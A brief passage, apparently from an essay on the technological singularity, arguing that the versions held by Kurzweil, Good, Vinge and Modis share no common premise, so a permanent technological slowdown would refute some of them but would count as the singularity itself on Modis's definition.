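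A critic could refute all the versions at once only by attacking a premise they all share, and there may not be one. For example, a permanent slowdown in technology would count against the versions held by Kurzweil, Good and Vinge. But Modis uses "singularity" for the moment when growth stops speeding up, so on his definition the slowdown would show that the singularity had already happened.
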